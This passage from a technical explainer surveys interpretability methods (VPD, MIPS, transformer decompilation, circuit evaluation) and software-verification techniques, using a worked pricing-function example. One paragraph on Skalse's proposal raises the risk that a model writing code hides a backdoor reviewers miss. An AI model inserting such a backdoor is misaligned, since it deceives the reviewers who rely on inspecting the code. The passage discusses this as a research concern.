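- how often each part is important, which encourages a part that does two unrelated jobs to split
- the size of Δ.

The damaging choices matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removed all the "unneeded" parts together could drop the pair, and the reader would not learn about two strong opposing effects in the model. Removing either part alone shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

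Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 parts that are in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) are important at any one position. Many parts in the attention layers span several heads, so examining one head at a time would miss them. The team also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

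The reduction is still far from exact. With all the parts active and only Δ removed, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72. When only the important parts are kept, it rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some combinations of the parts that VPD marks as unneeded also aren't safe to remove. In a search for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The team argues that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but a reviewer can't assume that the parts marked as unneeded do nothing.

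VPD gave lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. With matched objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it was more robust to being scored on an objective it had not been trained on.

### MIPS, from a network to Python

All these reductions are still networks, and a reader has to work out what they compute. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went further and converted small trained networks into Python. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. At step *i*, the network combines the new item *x*ᵢ with its hidden state *h*, a list of numbers that serves as its memory:

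*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ), and the output is *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ).

Take the task of adding two binary numbers digit by digit, starting from the right.

1. **Train.** MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. **Simplify.** Many different sets of weights compute the same function. MIPS transforms the weights into an equivalent set with more zeros and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
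3. **Encode the states as integers.** MIPS records the hidden states over many inputs. For addition, they fall into four tight clusters, enough to store two bits: the latest output digit and the carry. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
4. **Build a finite-state machine.** With a limited set of states, a lookup table can give the next state and the output for every state and input.
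5. **Find formulas.** Symbolic regression searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.
6. **Write Python.** MIPS puts the formulas into a standard loop.

For addition, the table depends only on how many of the two digits and the carry are 1:

| Number of 1s | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is 1 when the count is odd, and the new carry is 1 when the count is above 1. With clearer variable names than MIPS gives, the program amounts to this:

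```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digits.append(carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i])
        carry = int(carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1)
    return digits
```

The network arrived at this method, which children learn at school, without being given it. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove by hand that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Such a proof is much easier for a few lines of Python than for a network.

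When the hidden states store whole numbers instead of bits, MIPS looks for regular spacing between them. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Whether the resulting program is readable often depends on the simplification step. The program for summing the last five numbers is full of constants such as 198 and 483 until simplification reduces it to storing those five numbers and adding them.

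MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a task counted as solved only if the program was always right. It handled binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Some networks were so noisy that their lookup tables had a few wrong entries, which kept the search from finding a formula. Others stored information in continuous quantities, for instance to track which number had occurred most often, and had no small set of states to find. The 62 tasks exclude any that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate doesn't cover networks that made errors.

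### Decompiling transformers

Recurrent networks are easier to replace with a sparser network or a readable program than transformers are, because they carry all information from earlier inputs in one hidden state. Transformers can attend to every earlier position, and their activations often mix many features.

Two groups have made the problem easier by choosing which transformers to work on. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) uses transformers compiled from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and trains a model to recover the code from the weights. More than 70% of the recovered programs computed the right function, but compiled weights are much tidier than weights from ordinary training.

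In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained their own networks, using a design that forces them to be readable. After training, each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP typically combines two numbers. Statistical checks then identify which position a head copies from, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each MLP. For example, one network computes whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and its code simplifies to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which is exactly right for bits. The extracted programs were fully correct on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked for continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas cannot express, and the design may need more layers as inputs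 get longer.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate an entire small GPT-2-style transformer into a RASP-like program, with a separate variable for each path through the layers. They then delete what has little effect and replace learned matrices with standard operations where they can. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation would have 16,201,616 lines. The final program has three lines, which in effect count each character and choose the one with the highest count.

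This worked only for networks that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Networks that still worked on the longer sequences could be decompiled into programs for nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) and for all eight algorithmic tasks on which any network handled those lengths. Networks that failed on the longer sequences could not be decompiled, which the researchers take as evidence that they had not learned a simple program. This is awkward for a reviewer, because the networks that rely on unreliable shortcuts are the ones that most need inspection.

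A program counted as a success if it matched all the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, so it may differ from the network on up to one input in ten. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program of this kind, though parts of it might.

### Having a model write the program

A network that can't be made readable might still be able to write a readable program, which doesn't need to resemble the network. Joar Skalse proposes this in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a 2023 blog post. People can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but unless they are good at chess, they have to trust a chess player's moves. Skalse suggests asking the network for a readable program that plays chess, checking the program, and then trusting its moves.

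His main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test it on every prompt. If the model instead wrote a system of explicit medical rules, developers might be able to establish that no input leads to that recommendation. The transformation rules in the previous section are a small version of the same idea.

Such a program might not exist for harder jobs, such as running a company. Skalse replies that interpretability research will then also fail on a network that does the job, because anyone who fully understood the network could write down what it does as a readable program. So if strong interpretability is possible, readable programs exist for every important task that AI can do.

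One commenter argued that intelligence may be irreducibly messy, because every example so far, in brains or in deep learning, comes from a large mass of optimised computation and none from hand-written rules. Skalse thinks this is probably true to some extent, but points out that the objection applies equally to strong interpretability. The same commenter doubted that anything short of a generally intelligent AI could write such a program for general intelligence. Skalse agrees, and says the aim is to get systems people can trust, whether or not a very capable AI writes them.

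Skalse concedes that the approach still depends on the network writing the code without hiding a backdoor that reviewers would miss. He expects this to be easier to ensure than the safety of a network that acts on its own, because writing software doesn't require lasting goals. His argument is more convincing for a model that returns one function than for an agent that works on a large project for days.

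Another commenter argued that rules written for hard tasks fail on edge cases. The commenter thought special-case rules would probably be less reliable than a small trained network at judging whether a review is positive or paraphrasing a sentence. Skalse had no counterexample, but answered that the main problem with rule-based systems is the labour needed to build them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years, but he said a fleet of AI programmers could do 1,000 years' worth of work in a weekend. He would also accept somewhat worse performance in exchange for transparency.

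This answer addresses the effort of writing the rules but not how they interact, and it makes review harder. Nobody could read 1,000 years' worth of code, even if every line were clear. Length also weakens the existence argument, because full understanding of a network might consist of millions of simple facts, and a program containing them all would be readable in principle but too long for anyone to finish. VPD's 10,000 parts come from a model with only 67 million parameters.

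### Whether a model can find the program

Even if a short program exists, a model may not be able to find it. Factoring the product of two large primes, for example, has a short answer that anyone can check by multiplying, but nobody knows a fast way to find it on an ordinary computer. Skalse acknowledges that people can do many things they can't program a computer to do, and that language models may be in the same position. He treats this as a question for experiments.

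The MIPS benchmark gives a small test, because every task in it is defined by a simple rule. GPT-4 Turbo, given a few example numbers and three attempts to write a program for each task, solved 30 of the 62, including 11 that MIPS missed. MIPS solved 13 of the other 32, which left 19 simple programs that neither found. A current model would probably find most of those 19. Tasks such as paraphrasing are harder, because nobody has a good program to aim for.

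In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) took an approach between these extremes, using a language model to write programs that stand in for attention heads. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 where a head had attended in simple children's stories, and it wrote a Python function to predict this from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The best available program for each head overlapped with its real attention by 69% on average in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where 100% is a perfect match.

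For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so the method worked mainly by producing many plausible programs and choosing among them.

The researchers then replaced the best-matched heads with programs and ran the networks. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case. Some of those heads may have contributed little, since in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did about as little harm as replacing them, up to roughly a quarter of the total. The programs also determine only where a head attends. The network's own weights still determine what the head passes on, and the MLPs are unchanged.

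## From one execution to other inputs

The dynamic slice of `total(50, 2, "UK", None)` is lines 2, 8 and 11. If the next British customer orders 101 items at the same price, the full program multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050, takes off the 20% bulk discount, adds 20% tax and returns 4848. The three lines leave out the discount and return 6060. They account exactly for the run they came from, in which the order had only two items and got no bulk discount.

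A reduction made from a few executions can be wrong about other inputs in three ways. It can omit parts that the observed runs did not use, such as lines 6 and 7 here. It can include parts that the method kept by accident, as ddmin did with lines 6 and 7 when it worked on raw lines. Or the reader can misunderstand a reduction that contains the right parts. For example, `total(2, 2, "France", None)` returns 4, so someone who saw only the numbers might conclude that the function adds price and quantity.

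People are less likely to misdescribe what code does than what part of a network does, because they can read an operation such as multiplication directly in the code. They have to guess what a network component does from examples, which is how researchers came to mislabel the 6-plus-9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Adding more runs

The simplest way to find missing parts is to combine the slices from several runs.

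| Run | Dynamic slice of the return value |
|---|---|
| `total(50, 2, "UK", None)` | 2, 8, 11 |
| `total(50, 101, "UK", None)` | 2, 6, 7, 8, 11 |
| `total(50, 2, "UK", "SAVE10")` | 2, 4, 5, 8, 11 |
| All three combined | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 |

The combined slice is the same as the static slice. In a large program it would usually be smaller, because it leaves out code that no run used, including some that other orders may need. (A relevant slice would have included line 6 after the first run alone.)

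Combining slices also collects the accidental parts of every run. A majority vote keeps only the parts that appear in most slices, which removes many of these accidents but can also remove needed code. In the table, lines 4 to 7 each appear in only one of the three slices, so a vote would delete both discounts. Voting is suitable only when all the runs should depend on the same parts.

Coverage tools help a tester decide which runs to add by recording which lines ran and which way each condition went. The first run in the table executes eight of the ten lines below the header and covers three of the six possible condition outcomes, counting the choice of tax rate on line 8 as a condition. Adding `total(50, 101, "France", "SAVE10")` brings both to 100%.

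Tests with full coverage can still miss a fault. Suppose the bulk discount should start at 100 items, so line 6 should use `>=` instead of `>`. Orders for 2 and 101 items cover both outcomes of the condition, but they get the same price with either operator. Only an order for exactly 100 items reveals the fault. Coverage is even less informative for a standard transformer, because a single prompt runs every head and MLP.

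A tool can also use the extra runs to describe the conditions under which a reduction held. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for likely invariants, properties that were true in every observed run:

1. It records the values of variables at chosen points, usually where each function starts and ends.
2. It checks a long list of candidate properties, such as "`x` is constant" or "`x` is never greater than `y`".
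3. It discards a candidate as soon as one run violates it.
4. It drops candidates that could easily have survived by chance.

For step 4, suppose a variable takes 100 different whole numbers equally often, and zero is one of them. The chance of not seeing zero in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the tool should not report that the variable is never zero. The chance of not seeing zero in 500 runs is about 0.7%, so if it still hasn't appeared by then, a tool with a 1% cut-off would report the property.

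On a sample of ordinary orders to `total`, such a tool might find that `coupon` is always `None` and `qty` is never above 60. A programmer could add both conditions to the three-line reduction as checks. An order for 101 items would then stop with an error instead of returning 6060. But likely invariants describe the runs in the sample, which may cover only some of the inputs the code can handle. The `qty` check would also reject an order for 61 items, which the three lines price correctly.

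### What 300 matching runs establish

Suppose someone runs a reduction and the full program on *n* randomly chosen orders, and the results always match. Let *p* be the share of all orders on which they would differ. A random order gives a match with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of *n* matches in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were large, so many matches would be unlikely. At 95% confidence, we rule out any *p* for which the probability of *n* matches is below 5%. The largest *p* that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

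*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/*n*) is about *e*^(−3/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 1 − 3/*n*, which gives the rule *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 300, the exact formula gives 1 − 0.99006 = 0.99%, and the simple rule gives 1%. So 300 matches rule out a failure rate above about 1%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 orders a day could still charge the wrong price on about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 matching runs.

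Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, use the same reasoning to measure how much a circuit's output differs from the model's. They calculate that with 59 random prompts, the largest divergence in the sample is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

These calculations assume that the samples are independent, that nobody adjusted the reduction to fit them, and that the inputs in use come from the same distribution. Suppose the sample came from private customers, who almost never order more than 100 items, and the shop then starts selling to businesses, which order more than 100 items one time in five. The three lines would give the wrong price on 20% of business orders, although the 1% limit was correct for private customers.

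Random testing can miss a rare trigger even if the distribution of inputs never changes. If one order in 5,000 uses the coupon, a random sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing no coupons. The 1% bound is still correct, because the three lines fail on only 0.02% of orders, but a sample without coupons doesn't test how the code handles them. A tester would need about 15,000 random orders for a 95% chance of seeing one. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses deliberately to exploit a fault.

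### Prompts on which a circuit and its model disagree

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on prompts of the kind each circuit was meant to explain. Two were the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The third was in a small transformer that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement activations, making a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

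| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are poor. A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the words the model favours about 170 times less probability than the model does. This is partly because the test is harsher than the original one, since the replacement prompt could mention a different object and place, whereas earlier tests changed only the names.

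The worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight different objects, so a wider range might expose other gaps. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, which had an argument called `file`. The circuit tended to predict `file` even though the test prompt did not contain it.

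The greater-than circuit did better. In its worst pairs, the test prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the replacement prompt had a very early one. In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's.

These failures differ from those on prompts that repeat both names, where GPT-2 itself often chose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on those prompts.

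A circuit can also fail to reproduce the model's answers on inputs where the model makes mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split prompts by whether the model answered correctly and measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the model. On the indirect-object task with mean ablation, the hand-made circuit and three automatically found ones matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The hand-made circuit scored 0.956 on normalised faithfulness even though it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. On most prompts where GPT-2 picks the wrong name, this circuit picks the right one, so it can't show a reviewer why GPT-2 went wrong.

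GPT-2 makes few errors on this task (225 on one set of 26,000 prompts), so they hardly affect an average score. But their rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Google's Gemma 2 got 38% of the hard science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit, yet the circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Some of the remaining gap arises because the model tends to favor its wrong answers by small margins, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the indirect-object task remained. They then searched for components missing from the hand-made circuit. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct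 answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had therefore left out heads that carried much of the information about the model's errors.

### Simplifications that fail on new kinds of input

Researchers also simplify a network's activations, for example by keeping only the principal components, the few directions in which the activations vary most, or by replacing similar activations with one shared value. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models simplified in these ways still match the original on unfamiliar kinds of input. They trained transformers on correctly nested brackets and on code completion, and held back inputs that differed systematically from the training data.

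The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on these new ones. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs but the simplified version did not, so a reader would underestimate the model. In other cases, the simplified version generalised better than the original, which is worse for a reviewer, who would expect the real model to work on inputs where it fails.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a possible reason. In one small network that computed an easy feature and a hard one, two principal components were enough to recover the easy feature perfectly, but recovery of the hard feature was no better than chance with fewer than four. If familiar inputs require only the easy feature, nobody will notice that the simplification has lost the hard one until an input requires it.

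### Several circuits for one task

Most work on circuits averages over many prompts and reports one circuit for the task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using a method called ACC++. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted prompt:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit for the right answer.
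2. For each attention head among them, split the matrix that sets its attention into separate directions, using singular value decomposition. Each earlier component's contribution along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal adds to the head's attention to the chosen word, allowing for competition from the other words.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
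5. Repeat from step 2 for the heads that sent those signals.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced the prompts that each of three models answered correctly, then grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared.

Each model used more than one circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two families by whether the right answer was the first or second name in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, an open research model of similar size, they split mainly by the prompt's wording. The grouping in Gemma 2 was weaker and followed neither factor closely. Franco and colleagues represented each family by the circuit that was closest on average to the others in it.

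The two GPT-2 families use some of the same heads in different ways. For example, one name-mover head receives very different signals in each. Four earlier heads mark the second name when it is the right answer, using a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as the second item in a pair, while the model relies on more general signals about repeated structure when the right answer is the first name. A list of heads would not show this difference. The labels are less certain, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma had an explanation that passed a statistical test.

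### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers kept this rule fixed but varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

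The circuits differed from one another, but most of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit. Repeated searches within one band gave an overlap of only 0.39.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on prompts from that condition and by 73 points on the others. They call the result phantom specialisation, because edges that look specialised for one kind of word help about as much with the rest.

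This test may be weaker than it looks. The paper defines the specific edges as those found under only one condition, but in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all the circuit's other edges. Many of these also occur in other bands' circuits, so we would expect them to help elsewhere.

Another experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the circuits. The researchers replaced the activations at the last word with those from a different prompt and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

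The tests can also detect a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used separate components for the two tasks, and in those six the edges for one task gave no benefit on the other.

But circuits for the same computation are not always interchangeable in practice. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. A reviewer who extracted a circuit from common words alone would have a reduction that often fails on rarer ones.

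The same study shows how much a looser test can raise a circuit's score. Suppose a circuit contains only the edge from head A to the output, but A also sends information to heads B and C. Edge-level evaluation lets A's real value reach the output but replaces what A sends to B and C. Source-level evaluation lets A's real value reach all three because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, so this test includes connections that the search had rejected.

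Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the edges common to all five conditions, a core much smaller than the full circuits. On that core, the source-level scores were higher by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rose from about 12% to 97%.

The core does badly at edge level because it includes only the edges that every search found. Keeping edges found for at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results.

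### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies varied different things and measured circuits at different levels of detail.

| | Franco and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between prompts | name order and wording | how common the words are |
| What a circuit consists of | signals into attention heads on one prompt | edges chosen over about 1,000 prompts |
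| Main comparison | how similar the circuits are | whether edges found for one condition help on others |

Both results can be true. Reversing the order of the names changes where the answer is, so the model may need another way to find it, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged. The edge-level method could also miss the kind of difference Franco and colleagues found, where the same head receives different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test for specialisation inside a component or at particular token positions.

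Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuit for one name order works on prompts with the other. Some of their families may contain different heads that do the same job, and they found pairs of heads in GPT-2 that seem to. The opposite signals into the name-mover head are good evidence that the model works differently on the two orders, but running each family's circuit on the other family's prompts would show how much that difference matters.

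Until someone does this, majority voting across prompts is risky for a reviewer. It worked when only the frequency of the words changed. A vote that pooled both name orders in GPT-2 could discard signals that are necessary only for the smaller group of prompts, just as voting across the three runs of `total` would discard both discounts. Voting within each family of prompts and keeping the families separate is safer.

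Simple measures of overlap can't settle the question, because they depend on details that researchers often leave out. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring heads in each had an overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the models use mostly the same heads.

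However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. An earlier abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* described the set of selected heads as stable.

High overlap can be misleading even without ties. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same sparse model, the groups of connections it found overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. They recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline alongside any overlap.

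### When more inputs can't help

Sometimes several explanations fit every possible input, so further runs can't show which is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so there are only four possible inputs apart from small random noise.

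A search of every subgraph of the network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid readings, where a reading treats each neuron as a logic gate that matches its activations.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit still produced more than one explanation. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and tested whether changing those neurons had the same effect as changing the steps. They found 159 perfect matches across the two versions, and both versions fitted the network.

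The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but training on more than four made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

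These results come from toy networks, and the circuit search required only that a circuit give the right outputs by itself. A stricter test, such as also requiring that the excluded parts have no effect, might rule out many of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest such criteria, but they found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one.

The paper also questions whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may be enough that the explanation predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. All 85 circuits compute XOR correctly, so a reviewer who only needs the output can use whichever is easiest to read. But some circuits contain a given neuron and others don't, so they give different predictions about the effect of changing that neuron.

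## Statements that hold for every input in a range

Running the three-line slice of `total` on more orders puts a tighter limit on how often it can be wrong, but doesn't show whether it is right for any particular untested order. Symbolic execution can show this for whole classes of orders at once by running the program with symbols in place of actual values and recording the conditions that lead to each path.

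### The path condition of one run

As Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, a symbolic execution tool keeps a path condition and an expression for every variable. The path condition holds everything the inputs must satisfy for execution to get this far. At an `if`, the tool follows both branches separately, adding the condition to one path and its negation to the other.

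For the observed run, `total(50, 2, "UK", None)`, the records develop like this:

| Line | Value recorded | Condition added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `net` = price × qty | |
| 4 | | coupon ≠ "SAVE10" |
| 6 | | qty ≤ 100 |
| 8 | `tax` = 0.2 | country = "UK" |
| 11 | result = price × qty × (1 + 0.2) | |

The three entries on the right together form the path condition. Any order that meets it takes the same branches, so the full program returns price × qty × 1.2. The slice (lines 2, 8 and 11) also sets `net` to price × qty, sets `tax` to 0.2 because the country is "UK", and returns the same expression. The slice is therefore correct for every such order, assuming as before that the logging and banner calls have no other effects. The rounding also matches, because both versions do the same arithmetic in the same order.

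The slice is also correct for some orders outside the path condition. If the country is not "UK" and the other two conditions still hold, both versions return price × qty. The two paths together cover every order of at most 100 items without the coupon, which proves a claim that the first section only stated.

### Reaching the other paths

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") uses path conditions to choose new test inputs. *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics* (2019) describes it as a loop. The tool runs the program on an actual input, collects the path condition, negates one part of it, and asks a constraint solver for an input that fits. If the conditions were φ₁ to φₙ and the tool negates φᵢ, the new input must satisfy

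φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬φᵢ.

The later conditions drop out because the program may reach different ones after it takes the other branch. From the observed run, the tool could generate these inputs:

| Condition negated | New input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| country = "UK" | coupon ≠ "SAVE10", qty ≤ 100, country ≠ "UK" | `total(50, 2, "France", None)` |
| qty ≤ 100 | coupon ≠ "SAVE10", qty > 100 | `total(50, 101, "UK", None)` |
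| coupon ≠ "SAVE10" | coupon = "SAVE10" | `total(50, 2, "UK", "SAVE10")` |

The last row needs one attempt, while a generator of random six-character codes would probably miss the coupon even in a million attempts. According to Baldoni and colleagues, symbolic execution tools at Microsoft found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (running programs on automatically generated files) discovered during the development of Windows 7.

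A solver can also search directly for an error in a reduction. For example, it can find that the program and the slice return different prices for an order of 101 items, because the slice leaves out the bulk discount.

The difficulty is the number of paths. `total` has only eight, but each additional independent condition doubles the number, so 30 conditions give over a billion. Loops also multiply paths. If a function decides separately for each item in a basket whether to apply a discount, a basket of 20 items gives over a million paths. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing techniques reduce this problem but don't solve it, and that constraint solving is still the main bottleneck.

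Code outside the program causes a different problem. Suppose line 4 checked the coupon with a payment server. The tool would see the server return "no" but would have no condition on `coupon` to negate, so it might never reach line 5. Untracked code can also make a path condition wrong, in which case a guarantee for that slice may not hold. Baldoni and colleagues cite a study in which over 60% of generated inputs took a different path from the one the tool had predicted.

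### Following ranges instead of paths

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, avoids the growth in the number of paths by merging them. The tool tracks a simpler description of each variable instead of an exact expression, such as an interval that must contain the variable's value. Where two branches meet, it uses an interval that covers the possible values from both.

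Suppose prices run from 1 to 100 and quantities from 1 to 200, and the country and coupon can be anything:

| Point in `total` | Variable | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | `net` | 1 to 20,000 |
| After line 5, if it runs | `net` | 0.9 to 18,000 |
| Before line 6, branches merged | `net` | 0.9 to 20,000 |
| After line 7, if it runs | `net` | 0.72 to 16,000 |
| Before line 8, branches merged | `net` | 0.72 to 20,000 |
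| After line 8 | `tax` | 0 to 0.2 |
| Line 11 | result | 0.72 to 24,000 |

One pass through the code proves that every order in this range has a price above zero and at most 24,000. The true range is narrower, from 0.9 to 19,200, because the bulk discount applies only above 100 items. It can't reduce a price of 0.9 to 0.72, and it always reduces the largest orders. Intervals don't record such links between variables. If the shop capped order prices at 20,000, the tool would warn about a violation that can't happen.

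Loops need one more step, called widening. If a loop adds up prices of 0 to 100, the interval for the sum grows from 0–100 to 0–200, 0–300 and so on. The tool detects this growth and replaces the upper limit with infinity. It still proves that the sum is never negative, however many items there are.

An interval check would not catch the mistyped 0.09 on line 5, because the lower limit of the result would drop to 0.072, which is still positive.

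### Proof against a specification

Catching the mistyped discount takes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, one for `total` could read:

```
method Total(price: real, qty: int,
             country: string, coupon: string)
    returns (r: real)
  requires price >= 0.0 && qty >= 1
  ensures r == price * (qty as real)
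      * (if coupon == "SAVE10" then 0.9 else 1.0)
      * (if qty > 100 then 0.8 else 1.0)
      * (if country == "UK" then 1.2 else 1.0)
```

The `requires` clause is a precondition, which limits the inputs the guarantee covers. The `ensures` clause is a postcondition, which must be true whenever the method returns. If the body applies the coupon by multiplying by 0.09, the verifier can't prove the postcondition and rejects the program.

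Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust code) turn the code and specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. With all three tools, the reviewer has to read the specification but not the proof, and has to trust the checker and whatever turns the verified code into a running program.

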